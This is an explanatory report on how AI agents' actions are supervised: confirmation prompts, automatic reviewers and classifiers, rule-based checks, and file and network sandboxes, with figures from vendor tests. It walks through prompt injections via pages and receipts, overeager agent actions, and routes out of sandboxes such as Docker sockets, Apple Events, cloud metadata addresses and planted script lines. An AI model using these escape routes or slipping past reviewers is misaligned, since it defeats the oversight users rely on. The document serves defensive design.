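For the non-refundable room, p × L is €12. If q is 13.6%, asking saves about €1.63, barely more than it costs. If q falls to 5%, asking saves €0.60 and is no longer worth a minute of Kim's time. The same question can therefore be worth asking at the start of a session but not after fifty others. Kim would probably do better than this, since checking two dates is easier than reading a shell command.

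In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

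Letting an agent work and interrupting it when something goes wrong is a reasonable way to supervise an hour of programming, where mistakes often stay in files that the user can restore. It works poorly for a booking or an email, because a single click takes effect before anyone can interrupt. Users who stop approving individual steps still need a way to catch the few that cannot be undone.

### How false alarms swamp the real ones

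An agent that asks only before irreversible actions has to recognize them, and every false alarm uses up some of the user's attention. The following example combines figures from different studies to show the scale of the problem:

- Out of 1,000 actions, 8 are irreversible, in line with Anthropic's 0.8% estimate.
- The detector catches 76% of them, the share of high-risk actions that the trained WebGuard model caught.
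- It also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 992 actions. This rate is an assumption.

The detector then produces about 6 correct prompts and 50 false ones, and misses 2 irreversible actions, so only about one prompt in nine concerns an irreversible action.

The user also wants most of those actions. If 5% of them are mistakes, the user has to answer more than 180 prompts for each mistake the detector finds, and few people would still be reading the prompts carefully by then.

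The false-alarm rate has a large effect because harmless actions are so common:

| False-alarm rate | True prompts | False prompts | Share of prompts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 6 | 84 | 7% |
| 5% | 6 | 50 | 11% |
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 | 60% |

The first and last rates are Anthropic's measurements for two versions of its coding reviewer, so we can't use them to estimate how many false alarms a browser agent would raise. But they show that reducing false alarms can make prompts far more informative, even if the reviewer catches no more irreversible actions.

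A detector can also interrupt users less often because it misses more risky actions. WebGuard (Zheng et al.) considers even 95% detection too low for payments and legal commitments, because 1 in 20 risky actions would go undetected. Its design lets users choose whether the agent pauses for low-risk actions too or only for high-risk ones. When it pauses, the user can approve, reject or revise the action.

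*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector with a penalty for blocking a safe action and a larger penalty for letting an unsafe one through. This follows the same reasoning as the rule, since a missed danger usually does more harm than an unnecessary question.

In a sequence of 1,024 tasks involving safety risks and attacks, 74.7% ended in an unsafe outcome without a guard. A fixed guard reduced this to 28.1%, and the full system reduced it to 14.0% while completing far more tasks than the fixed guard alone. Most of the improvement over a fixed version of the same system came from updating its written safety rules and memory after each task. Retraining the detector contributed about four percentage points. After each task, the system also received feedback from the benchmark on whether the outcome had been safe, which a real user often can't provide.

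### Letting the agent decide when to ask

The simplest arrangement is to make the agent responsible for asking. Willison, in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes the instructions that Rehberger extracted from Operator in 2025. Under them, Operator had to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart. The agent therefore asks just before the commit point, when the user can see the finished email or order.

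OpenAI also trained the model to ask. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, it asked for confirmation an average of 92% of the time when it should have. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives results for Operator's successor from July of that year:

| Situation | Asked when it should have |
|---|---|
| Relevant actions overall | 91.0% |
| Editing permissions, for example on shared documents | 100.0% |
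| Sending high-stakes messages | 99.9% |
| Completing financial transactions | 100.0% |

OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The results for critical actions are more reassuring, but they come from OpenAI's own tests, and the card omits the number of cases.

These figures measure whether the agent asks, not whether the user then catches the mistake. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that confirmations had reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%, apparently assuming that users catch nearly all of them. If users caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, confirmations would stop about one mistake in eight (0.92 × 0.136). The real figure is probably in between, because a short email followed by "Would you like me to send it?" is easier to judge than a technical command.

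Agents also ask because they are unsure what the user wants. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. These questions are useful, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

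The main weakness of this arrangement is that the model deciding whether to ask has also read the hostile page. A prompt injection that can make the model send an email may also be able to make it skip the question. Several products therefore give the decision to something other than that model.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Chrome's design, as Parker described it in December 2025, has a second model check each action that the main model proposes. This model, the User Alignment Critic, works as follows:

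1. The main model reads the web page and proposes an action.
2. The critic receives information about the action, but no unfiltered web content.
3. It judges whether the action serves the user's stated goal, and approves or vetoes it.
4. After a veto, the main model gets feedback and makes a new plan. If the vetoes continue, it can return control to the user.

If a malicious hotel review leads the main model to open Kim's bank site, the critic should flag the action as unrelated to finding a room. It is less able to catch a booking for the wrong nights, because it sees little of the page and the action still looks like what Kim asked for.

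Besides asking the user to confirm signing in with a stored password, Chrome asks before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, which it recognizes from a fixed list. Before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions, the agent "will try to pause" for permission, or ask the user to complete the next step. Parker's wording is appropriately cautious, because a model has to recognize some of these actions, whereas the browser can look up a bank's address on the list. He doesn't say how often the critic or the confirmations miss an action.

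### Codex's approvals and automatic reviewer

Codex separates what a command can do from when the agent has to ask. By default, an agent on a user's machine needs approval to edit files outside the project or use the network. These settings and the details below were current in May 2026.

By default, approval requests go to the user. If the user selects automatic review, a second agent handles eligible requests. It looks for data theft, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions, and then sorts each request by risk:

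- It can allow low-risk and medium-risk actions if its policy permits them.
- It allows high-risk actions only if the user has given enough authorization and no rule forbids them.
- It refuses critical-risk actions.

The automatic reviewer checks only actions that already need approval, so it can't make up for a grant that is too broad. If a user has given commands open access to the network, a command can use that access to send out data without any review.

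If the review session fails or times out, or Codex can't interpret the reviewer's answer, the action doesn't run. Engineers call this "failing closed". An attacker can't get an action through by crashing the reviewer, but a faulty reviewer can stop the agent's work.

Anthropic commissioned a test that gives some idea of how much the reviewer helps. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of runs with Codex's full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Some of that reduction may come from the tighter limits Codex keeps in automatic review mode. The test also used Trajectory Labs' browser tools instead of Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

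None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models when Anthropic's reviewer was in use. But the average success rate against Claude was 0.09% without the reviewer, so these attacks are a poor test of what the reviewer added.

### Tool labels are the supplier's claims

Codex also uses labels to decide when to ask for approval. A connected app or MCP server can label a tool "destructive" or "read-only". OpenAI says that calls to a tool labeled destructive always require approval, even if the tool is also labeled read-only.

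This is a sensible way to resolve a contradiction, but both labels are only the supplier's claims about the tool. This check, like the setting that blocks tools marked as destructive, can miss a tool whose supplier left the label off, perhaps to show customers fewer prompts. An attacker who publishes a tool could also mislabel it.

When a supplier labels a tool as destructive, the host should believe the label, because suppliers have little reason to describe a harmless tool that way. Before treating a tool as safe, the host needs more than the supplier's label, such as its own testing or a credential that can't delete anything.

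### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing the user's approvals. In August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another mode. On 22 October, it said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the next week.

In Claude Code, auto mode allows simple file reads and edits inside the project. It sends most other actions, including shell commands and web fetches, to a two-stage classifier. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about it more carefully.

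The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain a prompt injection. The drawback is that if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a particular job, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

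The undated engineering post gives these results for an early version:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed among 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure represents about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

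In the experiment with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that auto mode would have allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different tasks.

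Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks and found more that it missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than ordinary use, so the rate on everyday work may be quite different.

Auto mode is probably safer than a user who approves every prompt without reading it, but not necessarily safer than one who reads them. Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The evidence comes almost entirely from programming. A classifier that recognizes a dangerous shell command may be worse at judging whether it is safe to click a button on a hotel site.

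Under the rule, an automatic reviewer can also check far more actions than a person could, because its q doesn't fall as the session goes on and asking it takes almost no effort. A false alarm usually causes one retry instead of an interruption. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if it is running without one.

### ActGov's fixed checks

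A language model that reviews an agent's actions can misjudge them. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that limits the model's role to extracting specific facts, such as whether an email address came from the user or from an untrusted page. Fixed rules then determine what happens to the call.

The rules form three layers:

- Task permissions limit the agent to the tools and resources that the user's request requires.
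- Hard rules deny certain actions regardless of the task. One denies a travel reservation if the model made up the hotel's name instead of taking it from the catalog.
- Conditional rules require approval or escalate the decision when the facts are uncertain, for example when the model made up an important argument itself.

A language model drafts these rules before anyone uses the agent. A program called a solver then searches for any combination of facts in which the rules would violate a stated safety requirement, and an administrator reviews the result. The solver can prove that the rules are consistent with the requirements, but not that the model will extract the right facts from an email.

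Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two sets of simulated tasks that include prompt injections. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent's model, the results were:

| Tasks | Rules | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | None | 8.6% | 76.7% |
| AgentDyn | Developed on AgentDyn | 0.7% | 60.0% |
| AgentDyn | Developed on AgentDojo | 0% | 10.0% |
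| AgentDojo | None | 6.1% | 87.8% |
| AgentDojo | Developed on AgentDojo | 0% | 75.5% |
| AgentDojo | Developed on AgentDyn | 0% | 22.4% |

ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks but also prevented some legitimate work. The loss of legitimate work was severe when the researchers applied rules from one set of tasks to the other, even though both sets include similar services. This makes the approach a better fit for a company whose agents do the same few jobs every day than for a browser agent that may visit any site. The results don't show how many questions a person would have to answer, which matters a great deal if people approve by habit.

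### Alternatives to asking

Some controls reduce the need for a question in the first place. Each one changes a different part of the rule:

| Alternative | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | The user takes the final step | The user may send it without reading it |
| Delay sending | L stays low until the delay ends | Somebody has to look in time |
| Cap spending | L can't exceed the cap | The agent can still buy the wrong thing |
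| Choose a refundable option | L falls | It may cost more |
| Approve a plan in advance | One question replaces several | The plan can't cover every detail |
| Refuse | The action doesn't happen | The task stays unfinished |

A draft works well for the email to the colleague, but booking a room that may sell out has no equivalent. If the agent delays sending, the delay should match the user's habits. An email the agent writes at 2:00, for example, could wait until 9:00 without inconveniencing the colleague.

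A spending cap doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it keeps working after the fiftieth prompt. But a €240 cap still allows a €240 mistake. A refundable room may be better, even at a higher price. With the earlier figures, it reduces the expected loss from €12 to €0.50, so it is worth up to €11.50 extra if Kim can't answer. If Kim is awake and reads carefully, asking is cheaper.

Plan approval seems promising because Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than individual commands. They may be disagreeing about how to write the code, so the difference doesn't prove that they would spot a dangerous step. Still, Kim can properly judge a plan like "Book one of these three hotels for 9 and 10 November, for at most €240". The agent then has to ask again only if it wants to do something outside the plan.

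OpenAI has also used constant supervision. In "watch mode", Operator and its successor, ChatGPT agent, paused on sensitive sites, such as email services, when the user became inactive or left the page. This lets the user catch mistakes that the agent doesn't ask about, but the agent saves little time if the user has to watch it write an email. On a help page for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI lists watch mode and confirmations among the safeguards and warns that they don't eliminate all risks.

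An agent can refuse the most serious actions even when a user is available. Operator was supposed to refuse banking transactions and stock trades, and it did so in 94% of synthetic tests of such high-risk tasks. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 92% and 98% for two versions of Operator. Trained refusals can therefore fail, so anyone who never wants an agent to move money should also withhold the bank login.

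When nobody can answer, refusing is the safest default for actions with a large L, but the agent can often do part of the task. If it finds Kim's room at 2:00, it could make a refundable reservation within the spending limit and save the email to the colleague as a draft. In the morning, Kim can check the dates, send the email, and cancel the room if the dates are wrong.

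## How access to the web differs from access to the operating system

The refundable room booking and the draft email are records on other companies' servers. Suppose Kim also wants the agent to save the hotel's confirmation in an expenses folder on a laptop, then run `totals.py`, a script that adds up the receipts in that folder. For that, the agent needs a grant of access to the laptop's operating system, the software that manages a computer's files and controls what its programs may do.

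People use "read", "write" and "full access" to describe permissions for both the operating system and the web, but the terms don't mean quite the same thing in each case.

### Five differences

| | Web grant | Operating-system grant |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Requests to remote services | Files and running programs on one machine |
| Who owns what the agent affects | Usually somebody else | Usually the user or an employer |
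| Who enforces the limit | Software on the user's side, and the remote service | The machine's own operating system |
| How people repair damage | With the other party's help, if at all | Often from a backup |
| Who else the agent can harm | Recipients, businesses and strangers | Mostly people who share the machine or its files |

A read-only limit is much firmer for files than for websites. A laptop's kernel handles every attempt to open a file, so it can tell whether a program is trying to read the file or change it, and it returns an error if a command tries to edit a read-only receipt. On the web, the hotel's server determines what a GET request does, so Kim has to trust the hotel to follow the standard.

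Ownership matters because Kim can let an agent do anything with Kim's own receipts, while a website's owner may object to what the agent does there, as Amazon did. Ownership also affects enforcement, because Kim's laptop can enforce a file rule by itself, but the hotel or mail provider decides what to do with any request that reaches it. As of September 2026, OpenAI told users that permission settings for a connected app control how ChatGPT uses the app, but don't change access in the source system. Telling ChatGPT not to send mail therefore doesn't reduce what the token behind the connection allows.

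Restoring a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a disk's state at one moment, can undo an agent's changes to the disk but not what it has sent over the network. Suppose Kim's laptop takes a snapshot at 14:00, and at 15:00 the agent deletes the receipts and emails the colleague the wrong dates. Restoring the snapshot brings back the receipts, but the email stays in the colleague's inbox. The restore also erases everything saved on the laptop since 14:00, possibly including the agent's log of what it sent, so it is better to keep that log on another machine.

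Jin and colleagues list commands that delete, overwrite, send or publish under one heading, "irreversible side effect", among the threats to a local agent. That grouping is reasonable when there is no backup. A good backup usually makes deleting and overwriting repairable, but not sending or publishing. The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't write, or the agent could delete it along with the originals.

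Damage on the laptop mostly affects Kim, although the receipts may name clients. A colleague who copies the folder also gets whatever the agent left in it. A web action can affect other people immediately. For example, the hotel holds a room it could have sold, and the colleague may book a flight for the wrong day.

### Codex's permission profiles

OpenAI's Codex lets users set both kinds of limit in one permission profile. The profile applies to a sandbox, which is a set of restrictions that the operating system places around a running program. In July 2026, OpenAI listed three rules for files:

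| Rule | What commands can do |
|---|---|
| `read` | Open files and list folders |
| `write` | Read, create, change, rename and delete files |
| `deny` | Neither read nor write |

No rule lets an agent add files without also letting it delete them, so an agent that can save the hotel's confirmation in the expenses folder can also delete every receipt there. Gmail, by contrast, has a scope that allows changes to a mailbox but not permanent deletion.

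A more specific file rule overrides a broader one, but if two rules cover the same path, `deny` takes precedence over `write`, and `write` over `read`. Rules for network destinations can only be `allow` or `deny`.

A `deny` rule can also cover a pattern, such as every file whose name ends in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. On Linux and Windows, Codex may need to find the matching files before the sandbox starts, and it searches only to the folder depth the user sets. A password file in a deeper folder could then stay readable, even though the profile seems to deny access to it.

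Codex has three built-in profiles:

- `:read-only` prevents commands from changing files.
- `:workspace` lets commands write in the project's folders and in temporary folders.
- `:danger-full-access` removes the sandbox's restrictions.

`:workspace` apparently allows reading outside the workspace. OpenAI's sample for hiding the rest of the disk starts with `:workspace`, adds a rule that denies everything, and then reopens the few system folders that common tools need.

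### Two profiles for one folder

Kim could use the following profile when the agent only has to compare the receipts with published exchange rates:

```toml
default_permissions = "check-rates"

[permissions.check-rates.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.check-rates.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "read"

[permissions.check-rates.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.check-rates.network.domains]
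"rates.example" = "allow"
"help.example" = "allow"
```

Here `:minimal` stands for those system folders, and `:workspace_roots` for the expenses folder. To rename receipts and correct the script, Kim could use this one instead:

```toml
default_permissions = "tidy-files"

[permissions.tidy-files]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.tidy-files.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.tidy-files.network]
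enabled = false
```

Suppose one of the receipts contains hidden text that deceives the agent. Under `check-rates`, the agent's commands can't change any file, but they can read every receipt and send it to either listed site, by GET or POST. The harm depends mostly on what those sites do with the data. If `help.example` is a public forum, the attacker can read the receipts there. If both sites only publish their own information, their operators may receive private data, but the attacker probably won't. Commands are limited to these two sites only while the domain list is in force, which in Codex means that the proxy is running.

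Under `tidy-files`, commands can't send the receipts anywhere, but they can change the amounts, delete the files, or add a line to `totals.py` that uploads the whole folder. The added line can't connect while the agent tests the script in the sandbox, but it uploads the folder when Kim runs the script from an ordinary terminal the next day.

Kim can undo much of the other damage if the folder has a version history in Git. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the default workspace sandbox keeps the `.git` folder, where that history is stored, read-only. A deceived agent could then ruin the current files but not the saved versions, so Kim would lose only the work done since the last saved version. A profile gets such protections by extending `:workspace`. OpenAI's sample of an offline, writable profile starts from scratch and doesn't restore them, so it is safer not to copy that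 sample unchanged.

The two profiles cover only the commands Codex runs on the laptop. They don't cover connected apps, MCP servers, browser tools or cloud settings. Under `tidy-files`, an agent with a connected mail app could still email the receipts if that app's settings allowed it.

An offline profile blocks network access only for the commands the agent runs, so it also doesn't keep the receipts on the laptop. Anthropic pointed out in June 2026 that Claude Code sends the user's prompts, and the files Claude reads, to the model's provider with or without a sandbox. The same must be true of any agent whose model runs on another company's servers.

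### When a web-only grant is narrower

An agent that can run any program on Kim's laptop can open its own network connections, so full access to an operating system normally includes full access to the web. As of September 2026, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of a guide to permission modes, describes full access as permission to edit any file on the computer and run commands with network access, without approval. Full access may also include Kim's logins, because browsers store cookies on the disk. By contrast, an agent with only a fetch tool on its provider's servers can't open Kim's receipts.

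A web-only grant is therefore narrower as long as the agent can't run code on the host, the machine it works from, but it isn't necessarily less dangerous. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a cloud version of Claude Code that gives the agent full access to a server inside an isolated sandbox. If the agent wrecks that server, the user may lose an afternoon's work, whereas an agent with access only to Kim's mailbox could do more harm by sending one message.

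The cloud server is a reasonable place for broad access because it is disposable and holds few secrets. Not every isolated machine meets those conditions. OpenAI warns that if Codex has full access inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex's own credentials. The isolation protects the host, but not what the user brought into the container.

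### Web requests that reach a machine

A downloaded file usually changes nothing until a program opens it. But when an agent can install software, the installers it uses commonly run scripts written by the package's author. A browser agent that can't run programs could still save a malicious file to Kim's downloads as `hotel-invoice`, and Kim might open it.

Programs on a laptop also accept web requests from one another. A debugger, which developers use to inspect and control a running program, may accept commands from any program on the same machine without a login. As of October 2026, Anthropic warned that a command inside Claude Code's sandbox could use such a service to act outside it. This becomes possible on a Mac if the user turns on `allowLocalBinding`, which lets sandboxed commands connect to every service on the machine.

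Docker, a program that runs containers, accepts instructions through a Unix socket, a connection point for programs on the same computer. Anthropic says that letting a sandboxed command use Docker's socket effectively gives it access to the host. The command could ask Docker to start a container that can read and write the host's disk, and Docker isn't in the sandbox. In a Codex profile, this permission is one line in the network section:

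```toml
[permissions.project-edit.network.unix_sockets]
"/var/run/docker.sock" = "allow"
```

Somebody who reviews only the file rules would miss it. OpenAI calls such sockets an "escape hatch" and recommends using them sparingly.

Cloud computing makes the boundary even less clear. Companies manage rented servers through a console, an ordinary website with buttons for starting, stopping and deleting machines. An agent that can click anywhere on that site has close to an operating-system grant over every server that can be managed from that login. It may also be able to delete the backup snapshots, which would remove the usual way to repair the damage.

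An agent running on a cloud server may be able to control other machines without using the console. The server can look up information about itself at the address 169.254.169.254, often including temporary credentials for the cloud account, so a single GET request may be enough. Claude Code's sandbox now blocks connections to a permitted hostname that resolves only to that address, but versions before 2.1.284 connected to whatever address the hostname resolved to.

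### Files and programs that reach the web

A shell command can contact the web directly unless something stops it. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox gives each command a separate network space with no connection to the user's network. The command can reach only a proxy, which checks the name of the requested host.

The command could also get another program to make the connection. On a Mac, programs can control one another through messages called Apple Events. A command could use them to open a browser at an address containing Kim's data, and the browser would load it without the sandbox's limits. Claude Code blocks Apple Events by default. Anthropic says allowing them removes code isolation, because a command can then start other applications outside the sandbox without asking the user.

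The planted line in `totals.py` takes longer to work but is harder to prevent, because the agent has to be allowed to edit the script. OpenAI also lists other files that people or programs may run later, outside the sandbox: build steps, package installation scripts, and the startup files that a shell reads when someone opens a terminal. Kim should check what changed in any such file before running it.

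An agent's file changes can sometimes reach the web without anyone running anything. If a synchronization service copies the expenses folder to a shared drive, it uploads each file as soon as the agent saves it. Kim's colleagues then see the changes within seconds, even though the agent had no network access. Kim should therefore treat a grant for a synchronized folder as a web grant too.

### Why file and network limits need each other

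During a session, what a command can leak directly depends on two sets:

```
possible direct leaks = readable files × reachable destinations
```

The multiplication sign means every pairing of a file with a destination. If there are no files or no destinations, there are no pairings, and the command can't leak a file directly. Under `tidy-files`, there are no destinations. Under `check-rates`, the files are the receipts and the destinations are two websites.

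By default, Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing far more than reading. As of October 2026, a sandboxed command could write only to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user had added. It could read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords and keys. The list of permitted domains started out empty, so a command could not send those files anywhere. But if a user adds `github.com` to download a library, a command could also send any file it can read to GitHub, since anyone can publish there.

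Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both kinds of isolation:

| | Network limited | Network open |
|---|---|---|
| Files limited | The agent can misuse only what the task requires | The agent can send out any file it can read |
| Files open | The agent can plant something that removes the network limit later | The agent can do both immediately |

Anthropic's example for the upper right cell is SSH keys, files that let a user log in to other computers. With an open network, a deceived agent can send them out. Limiting what the agent can write doesn't help, because stealing the keys requires only reading them.

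An agent in the lower left cell, which can edit files but can't send anything, can still expose secrets, because the network limit applies to a command only while it runs, and the files it changes remain afterwards. Since version 2.1.216, users have been able to turn off Claude Code's file isolation and keep its network isolation. Anthropic warns that a command can then change a shell startup file, or Claude Code's own settings, and give itself wider access on the next run. It recommends the option only for work that the user trusts not to do this.

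With file isolation on, the sandbox protects some files even inside folders that commands may otherwise change. These include Claude Code's settings, the project's shell startup files and Git's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. A user can't exempt one of these files without turning off file isolation altogether.

The sandbox also prevents a subtler attack on Git. If the project's folder contains a file called `HEAD` and folders called `objects` and `refs`, Git may treat it as a repository and follow instructions stored there. On Linux, the sandbox deletes any of these three that appear while a command runs. The length of this list shows how hard it is to let an agent edit a project without also letting it run programs later. Anthropic had to work out which files other software takes instructions from, and it may have missed some.

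A settings file that comes with a downloaded project can't turn off file isolation either. If it could, a stranger could weaken the sandbox by publishing a project.

### How the sandbox affected prompts

In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. Previously, the agent needed the user's approval for most commands. In the sandbox, commands can run without approval unless they need access beyond fixed limits.

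A session that would have produced 100 prompts would then produce about 16, so a user might never start approving them out of habit.

Anthropic makes the product and reported the figure itself, without giving the number of users or sessions behind it. The figure measures interruptions, not prevented attacks. Anthropic wrote that the reduction was safe, but published no test of that claim alongside the figure. The reduction is probably different now for people who use auto mode, because a classifier already handles many of the questions they used to be asked.

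Anthropic also claimed in 2025 that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". Its current documentation is rightly more cautious, describing sandboxing as a way to reduce risk but not a complete boundary. A sandboxed agent can still damage the project it is working on and send data to any site on its allowlist.

As of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox was off by default and didn't work on Windows without a Linux environment. If the sandbox couldn't start, for example because a package was missing, Claude Code ran commands without it unless the user had chosen a stricter setting. On a Mac, Codex refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the chosen profile. This is the better default, because a user who has turned on a sandbox will assume it is working.

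Even when it works, Claude Code's sandbox restricts only shell commands. The tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. Denying a file to sandboxed commands doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it, and the sandbox's list of permitted domains doesn't limit the web fetch tool. Local MCP servers have the user's full access, as do hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically.

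Pre-approving commands for convenience can also undo the sandbox's protection. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, which normally requires approval from the user or the classifier. But if the user has already allowed every command that begins with `curl`, a common tool for sending web requests, that rule also approves the retry, and the command runs without a prompt and with no file or network limits. Users can turn off these retries, which is safer if they rely on the sandbox to contain a deceived agent.

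A virtual machine or container can put the whole agent behind one boundary, including the tools that the shell sandbox leaves out. The cloud version of Claude Code takes this approach and also keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox. When the agent uploads code, a separate proxy checks that the code is going to the permitted branch, then attaches the real credential. A deceived agent can't steal that credential or upload to another branch, but it can still put harmful code in the permitted one. Somebody therefore has to review the code before running it on a machine with more access.
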